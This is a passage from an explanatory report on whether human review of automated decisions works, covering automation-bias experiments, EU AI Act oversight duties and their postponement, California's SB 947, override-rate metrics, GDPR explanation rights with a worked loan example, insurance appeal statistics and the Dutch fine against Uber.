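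Doctors with high trust accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The researchers therefore added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8.

When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance at low trust by 13 to 31 percent, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust by 10 to 23 percent. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so reducing one kind of error did not increase the other by as much. Showing either kind of explanation in every case worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause before the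 final answer also reduced overreliance on the science questions when trust was high, even though it gave people no new information. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

These are the best results for both errors together, but they come from small groups (20 doctors for each version) and give more weight to people who often reported very low or very high trust. The added texts look like explanations but aren't quite transparency. The researchers had a language model write a case for and a case against every possible answer, right or wrong, and the system showed one or the other depending on how much trust the reader reported. An overseer who noticed that she got supporting arguments whenever she doubted the system might reasonably stop reading them.

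The method would also be difficult to use in a welfare office. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer trust from people's behaviour, so caseworkers would have to rate their trust after each claim. In the experiment, participants' ratings tracked the AI's performance partly because they found out after every case whether it had been right. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never find out whether the AI was right.

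## Whether reviewers have the duty, time and authority to intervene

A caseworker who spots a mistake needs permission to overrule the system and enough time to look into the case. She may also need a manager who won't hold the override against her. Lawmakers have begun to require some of this, most fully in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems for selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding on public benefits.

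### From information to intervention in the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

Article 14 deals with the overseer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

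- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of interpretation tools;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

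The list follows the overseer's chain quite closely. Items (a) and (c) are about comprehension, (b) is about a common reason for missing errors, and (d) and (e) are about intervention. All five describe what an overseer must be able to do, so an overseer who could reverse any output but never does is compatible with every item.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources. Article 14 lets providers specify measures for deployers to carry out, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could set a maximum caseload. But that would make its product look more expensive to run than a competitor's.

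IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to show who oversees a system tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can show that somebody has the job, but not whether that person has ever overruled the system or what happened when they did.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Requiring separate checks may avoid a problem in Skitka's study, where pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone. Those pairs shared a cockpit and could leave the checking to each other.

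### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

None of the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

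The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 13, 14 or 26, as the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, for AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply if other EU safety law protects people at least as well.

The high-risk duties apply later, or not at all, to systems already in use. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring model in November 2027, the duties won't apply to that model unless someone significantly changes its design after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefit claimant may therefore wait until 2030 for the protection of Article 14, and a borrower may wait for as long as the bank keeps its old model.

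The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

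Article 4 is the only one of these four articles in force so far, and a deployer can satisfy it with a course that teaches its staff nothing. This will matter less for overseers of high-risk systems once Article 26 applies, because that article requires them to be competent and trained. A required level of literacy would not have guaranteed good oversight, since ChatGPT's errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate its output, but it would have given deployers a reason to test what their staff had learned.

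### Awareness of automation bias as a legal duty

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine item (b) of the list. They point out that the Act gives the duty to the provider, while the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not how many files an overseer has to review, how tired she is, or whether anyone will hold her accountable for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together and give deployers a matching duty, but the Act's text doesn't state one.

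Their other objection is that awareness is the wrong target. A provider could treat item (b) as a notification requirement and add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual, but the evidence on warnings suggests this would achieve little. A lighter workload might help more, even without raising awareness.

A system's risk category under the Act also doesn't depend on its design, so an interface that encourages people to click "accept" does not make a system high-risk. A provider can also decide that an Annex III system falls under an exception, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Automation bias could still lead that person to change a correct assessment. The exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, which narrows this gap for decisions about individuals.

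The duty would also be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that awareness is a state of mind and that a single decision can rarely prove bias. When Kokje and colleagues showed people an AI's face-matching verdict only if it disagreed with their own answer, most of the answers that matched a wrong verdict were mistakes people had already made on their own. A court looking at one such decision could not tell whether the AI had caused it.

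Often nobody knows the right answer either. For these reasons, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps to see whether staff decided too quickly. That check would not have identified the students in the space-capsule experiment who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

A provider could also take the duty too far. If it designs the system to make overseers doubt every output, it protects itself, but the deployer and the affected people suffer when overseers turn good decisions into bad ones.

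There is still a good case for the provision. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Earlier rules could assume that a competent person with the power to intervene would do so, but providers of high-risk systems will have to plan for cases where such a person does not intervene.

Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier take this to mean that a regulator should ask whether the provider's measures worked, not just whether it took any. On that reading, adding a paragraph to the manual doesn't satisfy the requirement if overseers behave as they did before.

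The vague wording also has an advantage, because the research is unsettled. When people made their own decision before seeing the advice, they relied on it too much less often when judging photographs of meals, but more often when making predictions about students. If legislators had made that design compulsory, they might have made some oversight worse. Technical standards are easier to revise than the Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could cover workload.

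Oversight can also serve purposes that have little to do with automation bias. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that people defend it as a way to correct errors, keep somebody answerable, and bring empathy into decisions. In the paper's example, a teacher learns that a student with poor marks is caring for siblings at home, and extends the student's deadlines. More accurate grading software would not have revealed this, because the information was not in its data.

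But Corrêa and colleagues also find that the Act only partly supports these aims, in particular because it contains too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and nothing about how long it should last. The argument from answerability needs the most care because, on Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer who can't prevent a harm isn't morally responsible for it, and naming her only gives the organisation somebody to blame.

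### Tests of real human involvement

Other laws apply only if a computer made the decision without real human involvement, so lawyers have had to work out what counts as real involvement. EU data protection law, for example, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the EU's highest court considered whether the score had been decisive, even though a bank employee formally decided on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

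Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that such involvement must be more than a token gesture. Under the guidance, reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they must weigh it up, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account.

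California took a different approach to disciplining and dismissing employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed a broader bill that, HR Dive reports, he thought would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools. GovBuddy's full text of *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions, starting on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.

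The reviewer can do this with personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence. She can also use the data that produced the output. A stricter, earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation into the decision" by a human reviewer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026).

The committee describes a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose the company wants to dismiss a driver for 12 instances of unsafe driving. If the reviewer watches the footage, she will see the other cars, even though the system used the same data. If she only reads the system's list of incidents, she can confirm only that it contains 12. It is unclear whether the courts would treat that list as data "used to produce" the output or as part of the output itself, and much depends on which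 they choose.

The table shows how a review of the list alone would probably fare under each test.

| Test | Would reading the system's list of incidents be enough? |
|---|---|
| SB 947 as signed | Possibly, if the list counts as data that produced the output |
| SB 947 in June 2026 | Probably not, since she investigated nothing independently |
| ICO guidance | No, since she ignored the footage and any other factors |
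| AI Act | Unclear, since the Act sets conditions for oversight and no procedure for a single case |

California's law is also stronger because the reviewer's finding binds the employer. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee, whereas the AI Act requires only that an overseer can override the output and has the authority to do so. Under the California law, once someone shows in court that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This avoids much of the difficulty of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, since nobody has to show what the reviewer was thinking.

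However, the employer picks the reviewer, and the law sets no minimum training or time for the review. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs $60, an employer that cares only about money would skip it unless it expected to be penalized for more than 12 percent of skipped reviews. Damages and legal fees could make skipping much more expensive, but employees can't count on being able to sue. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause letting workers sue and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

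### Oversight as a reason to accept a flawed system

All of these laws are based on the assumption that better rules can make individual reviewers effective. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, rejected this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use algorithms they could not otherwise justify. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

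Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

The DWP responds to concerns about automated decisions by saying that an employee decides every case. Under Green's proposal, it would need evidence that employees clear honest claimants whom its advances model has flagged. The department's published measure can't provide that evidence, because it counts every refusal as a correct referral.

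Article 27 of the AI Act requires public authorities and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their oversight measures. They must send the results to a regulator, but they don't have to show that the measures work or get the public's approval.

Green's first claim is a little too strong if it means that overseers achieve nothing. Skitka's students rejected about a third of the wrong instructions, and the most experienced radiologists were right almost half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Catching even some errors helps the claimants whose cases are among them. The second claim depends on what an agency would do without an oversight rule. If it would drop the algorithm, the rule does harm by making the algorithm acceptable, but if it would let the algorithm decide alone, even a mediocre overseer may be an improvement.

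Institutional review can also become a formality, and it can't replace someone who looks at individual cases. A parliament might approve a fraud model after careful debate, and the model could still flag a woman because she changed address twice. Green adds a requirement to test in advance whether the person reviewing her case is likely to notice this. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

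### Professionals and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on whether oversight prevents discrimination. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair.

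The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers also found that participants needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

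This is stronger evidence about real overseers than most experiments with online workers, because the participants did this kind of work for a living. But their employers were not watching, and no real applicant's job or loan was at stake.

The result also doesn't show that the professionals were careless. Discrimination can be nearly invisible to someone who handles only a few cases. Suppose an AI chooses between equally qualified men and women, one pair at a time, and picks the man 60 percent of the time. Over 20 pairs, it would pick about 12 men. An AI that was equally likely to pick either person would still pick 12 or more men in 25 percent of such samples. An overseer needs to see about 100 pairs to distinguish a 60 percent rate from chance, and real cases are harder to judge because two applicants are almost never equally qualified.

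An analyst with records of a year's decisions could find the pattern in an afternoon. So a duty to prevent discrimination makes more sense for the people who watch a system over many cases than for those who approve its outputs one at a time. But the interviews suggest a problem that statistics won't solve, because an overseer who notices the pattern may decide that her employer doesn't want it corrected.

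### A target of 1 percent

Employers can explicitly ask staff to follow an algorithm closely. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide the public health insurance for older Americans. In November 2023, the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT that internal documents set naviHealth's staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted.

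One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, an employee had almost no room for her own judgement. If they applied it to her average, she could give one patient an extra week, but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Either way, she could have a strong reason to follow the estimate even if she had full formal authority to depart from it.

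The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth that month in federal court in Minnesota. One patient was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid for his care for about a year, until he died. The complaint also alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's estimates.

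UnitedHealth said that the lawsuit had no merit. It said that the tool was a guide to what care a patient might need, and that staff based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not on the tool. In February 2025, a judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead and dismissed others that conflicted with Medicare law, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

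The company's reply and the reported target can both be accurate. A tool can be a guide in the official procedure while a performance target makes people follow it. A simple model shows how. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a chance *p* that an output is wrong. A right decision is worth *b* to her, and overriding the system costs her *k*, in extra paperwork, awkward questions or a missed target. Accepting the output is worth (1 − *p*) × *b* to her and overriding it is worth *p* × *b* − *k*, so she should override when

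*p* > ½ + *k* / (2*b*).

If a case manager faces no penalty for overriding the output, she overrides whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is half as large as the value she places on a right decision, she has to be 75 percent sure that the output is wrong. If the penalty equals that value, she never overrides, even when she is certain. In signal detection terms, the target raises her threshold for overriding but does not change her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Better explanations would not help a patient whose case manager already knows that the estimate is too short.

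### What override rates can show

Regulators and deployers want a measure of whether oversight is real, and the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easy to collect. The ICO recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they have genuinely assessed it, the ICO may regard the decisions as solely automated. The second condition is needed because reviewers who check carefully will also routinely agree with a system that is nearly always right.

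Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. With *H* and *F* again standing for the shares of errors and of correct outputs that overseers override, the override rate is

*v* = *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*.

Each of the offices in this table has an override rate of 4 percent.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
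| 10% | 22% | 2% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 77.6% |

Overseers in the top row are perfect. Those in the bottom row choose which files to override no better than chance, and they leave accuracy lower than accepting everything would. A regulator who saw only the 4 percent figure could not tell the two groups apart.

The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of the system's error rate, because reviewers can't have caught more errors than they made overrides. If an audit finds that 10 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 2 percent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is correct.

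Comparing override rates also helps. If a deployer randomly assigns 1,000 outputs to each of two reviewers, and one overrides 1 percent while the other overrides 9 percent, they are applying different standards, though the figures don't show whose is better. If overrides fall from 8 to 2 percent just after managers introduce a target, and neither the system nor the mix of cases has changed, the target is the likely reason.

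In some workplaces, the approval rate for flagged requests doesn't measure automation bias. DWP employees approve some of the requests that the model has flagged, but they don't know which ones. They aren't resisting the model's advice when they approve one, so a low approval rate wouldn't be evidence of automation bias.

Success on appeal is an even less reliable guide. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At exactly those rates, patients would appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials and win 1.8 on average, and nobody would review the other 998. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent too high an estimate for the rest.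 A reversal may also depend on new medical evidence that no one had when the insurer decided.

A deployer can measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. A welfare office could add closed files with known right answers to reviewers' caseloads, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation. If staff caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 28 and 54 percent. Planting correct recommendations as well would show how often they override good advice.

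The test works only if the planted errors resemble the system's real ones and staff can't tell which files are planted. The office should also follow each planted case to the final decision. If a caseworker rejects the recommendation and her supervisor restores it to meet a target, the office learns that its staff can recognise the error but that a real claimant would still have lost her money.

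## Whether disclosure lets affected people contest a decision

If a reviewer misses an error or knowingly lets it stand, the affected person has to challenge the decision herself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, entitles her to information that might help. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems.

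### What she can demand in the EU

| Provision | When it applies | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | When a company collects her data, from her or from someone else | Notice of any automated decision-making, meaningful information about its logic, and its likely consequences for her |
| GDPR Article 15 | When she asks | The same information, and a copy of her data |
| GDPR Article 22 | When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects her | Human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision |
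| AI Act Article 86 | When a deployer bases such a decision on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 bars a company from leaving such a decision entirely to a computer unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards in the table apply when the decision is based on a contract or consent, while a law that authorises automated decisions has to set its own.

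If an official makes the final decision, the affected person generally can't use Article 22 of the GDPR unless the computer's output was decisive, as a credit score can be. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions that an official signs off. But it only entitles the affected person to an explanation, and doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. It is also limited to the systems listed in Annex III. The main rules for those systems start in December 2027, so she may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

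Decisions that involve an official are also harder to contest. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the affected person then has to find out what the official did with the system's recommendation. An official can misuse a good recommendation and make a bad decision, but can also compensate for a bad recommendation.

Many people don't know they have these rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware they could ask for human intervention. It also reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

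### A refusal over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means, because the GDPR doesn't define it. A woman the court calls CK had asked an Austrian mobile phone company for a €10-a-month contract. The company turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough.

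CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that contradicted the decision, because it suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied.

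The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. It held that this right is mainly meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

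The Court of Justice was probably right about formulas, since people who saw the exact rule in the credit card experiment by Belton and colleagues were worse at telling good decisions from bad ones. But a short explanation is also harder to check. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify what the agency told her. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give her all this. The explanation CK received obviously contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation consistent with the refusal would have given her no reason to doubt it.

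The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company can't decide for itself to refuse access on that ground. It has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. Someone independent can therefore examine the formula even if CK can't. The court also held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

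The court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check whether a company's records are correct, which comes from another part of Article 15. Anyone who wants to contest a decision should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data.

### One refused loan, three disclosures

An invented example shows why both are useful. A lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of annual income and two for every year in their current job. It subtracts one point for every €1,000 of debt, and five points if they live in an area where many borrowers have defaulted. Applicants need 30 points to get a loan.

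| | On file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | €34,000 | +34 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | +6 |
| Existing debt | €9,000 | −9 |
| Postcode | High-default area | −5 |
| Total | | 26 |

The lender refuses her application, but its file is out of date. She repaid €5,000 of the debt in the spring, and with the correct figure she would have 31 points and get the loan. She would also have 31 points without the postcode deduction, which she might be able to challenge as indirect discrimination if most people in the area belong to one ethnic group. The lender has also ignored her eight years of paying rent on time.

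The lender could send her one of three disclosures:

- Inputs: "We considered your income (€34,000), time in current job (3 years), existing debt (€9,000) and postcode."
- Main reasons: "The main reasons were your existing debt and the area where you live."
- Counterfactual: "With €4,000 more income, you would have been approved."

The counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the result, is accurate because the extra income would bring her to exactly 30 points.

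| Problem with the decision | Inputs | Main reasons | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debt figure is out of date | Exposed | Only hinted at | Hidden |
| Her postcode counted against her | Shows only that the lender considered it | Exposed | Hidden |
| The lender ignored her rent record | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden |
| The points system is unreliable for people like her | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

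The main reasons don't reveal the mistake about her debt, because she does owe money and may accept that €4,000 is too much. The list of inputs gives her a number she can compare with her bank statement.

The counterfactual reveals none of the problems. Another applicant could have an identical file and really owe €9,000. If the postcode deduction is lawful and she has no further evidence to offer, the lender was right, by its own standards, to refuse her. She would still receive the same sentence about €4,000 more income, so that sentence can't show applicants whether their refusal was correct or mistaken.

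Nearly meeting the threshold doesn't show that the refusal was wrong either. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical loan applicants, one aged 17 and the other 18. A lender can justify treating them differently because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

A counterfactual explanation can expose an error if it happens to mention the figure that was recorded wrongly. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. If the bank tells her the ratio she would have needed, she can work out that hers is already lower. But the bank might mention a different factor, so Huang and Grote think it should simply ask applicants to confirm their records.

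The wording also matters. If the lender in the example had recorded the applicant's income as lower than it was, "with an income of €38,000" might have alerted her to the error, but "with €4,000 more income" would not have.

The counterfactual could mislead her even as advice for a new application. Suppose she finds a new job that pays €38,000. She gains four points for income but loses six because her time in the job goes back to zero, so her score falls to 24. To reach 30 after changing jobs, she would need to earn €44,000. Huang and Grote discuss the general problem that counterfactuals often treat facts as independent when changing one changes another.

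### Who chooses the counterfactual

Several counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. The applicant would also have got the loan if she had owed €4,000 less, been in her job two years longer, or lived in another area. A lender that wants to avoid a dispute has good reason to mention her income and leave out her postcode.

Huang and Grote argue that people usually need different counterfactuals to challenge a decision than to reapply. Someone reapplying needs to know what she can change, such as her savings. If she suspects discrimination, she needs counterfactuals about characteristics she can't easily change, such as her ethnicity or age, so a one-sentence explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes.

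The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of characteristics, because changing one at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. A lender that tests one alternative for each of three characteristics, alone and in every combination, has to run seven tests (2³ − 1). For six characteristics, it has to run 63.

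An applicant may also need more information than a counterfactual provides. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down after taking personality tests. A counterfactual might have shown that a better result would have got him an interview, but he would still have needed evidence that his illness had affected his result and had little to do with how well he could work.

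In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause tiredness through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows all of this.

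Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system. Stewart proposes a similar right to test changed inputs and use the results in an appeal, without seeing the model's internal workings. In the loan example, the applicant could enter her real debt and see the refusal change to an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation could already include this kind of access.

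People who ask enough of these questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, so Huang and Grote would limit the number. They also accept that caseworkers cost money and that people who learn how a model works may be able to manipulate it. A lender could reduce the risk of reconstruction and privacy leaks by letting applicants change only a few facts at a time, but this would make some combinations of facts harder to test.

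Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than Huang and Grote, partly because they ask what would justify reversing a lender's decision, which takes stronger evidence than justifying a review, as Huang and Grote seek to do. If the lender in the example admitted that a different postcode would have changed the result, that would be a good reason to review the decision, but it would not prove that the applicant would repay the loan.

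### Whether people find the grounds

The experiment by Belton and colleagues comes closest to testing whether explanations help people find grounds for a challenge. People who saw the data notice were best at judging the decisions but least confident about challenging one, so a notice that helps people find errors may still leave them reluctant to act.

This fits the loan example, in which the inputs exposed the most problems. The inputs could be even more useful in real life, because an applicant can compare them with what she knows about herself. But participants only had to say that they would challenge a decision, so the experiment can't show how many would have done so.

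*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to study what experts require of explanations under the GDPR. Experts may know what the law demands, but they are not a good guide to what a refused applicant will notice in an explanation.

### How few people appeal

American health insurance provides unusually good figures on how often people use a right to appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers require advance approval for many treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

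That means patients appealed about 470,000 denials and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them, while 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If insurers would have reversed only one in five of the unchallenged denials on appeal, patients missed out on more than 700,000 reversals, nearly twice as many as they won. As in the UnitedHealth case, successful appeals can't show what share of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed.

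The figures show that people rarely use a right to appeal, even when those who do usually win. Not all of these decisions were automated, but the figures probably include some automated denials. KFF mentions that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests but doesn't say how often.

People appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and the share has risen since. In 2024, it ranged among insurers from 1.6 percent at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9 percent at CVS Health.

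American insurers must now also publish some of these figures on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed in 2025. The new figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become less successful.

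The insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. If an insurer reports that it reversed 0 percent of denials on appeal, a reader can't tell whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. A patient deciding whether to appeal may learn very little from these figures.

### What a challenge needs besides information

Someone who has found an error needs at least four other things:

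- A channel: she needs somewhere to send her evidence. The National Law Review advises businesses to set up effective procedures for dealing with objections to automated decisions.
- Time: she has to gather documents before any deadline, and she may also need the decision put on hold. A patient who wins an appeal may still have waited too long for treatment.
- Help: she may not know which facts about herself matter. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who needs a doctor to ask the right questions about her daily life.
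- A reviewer who can reverse the decision: without one, even a proven mistake stays in place.

The American figures suggest that it also matters whether an outsider checks the reviewer's decision. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent organisation. Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the marketplace. According to KFF, government inspectors have suggested that insurers are more careful in reviewing their own denials when they know an outsider will see the ones they uphold. The comparison can't prove this, because the programmes also differ in other ways, including the patients they cover.

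### The Uber drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended the accounts of some drivers in Europe for suspected fraud, which stopped them from earning through Uber. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports that the software flagged drivers who seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low customer ratings.

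The case began when PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French Uber drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

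The Dutch authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber on 21 August 2026. It found that Uber had illegally let computers decide alone to suspend drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and to remove drivers permanently if their ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped both violations.

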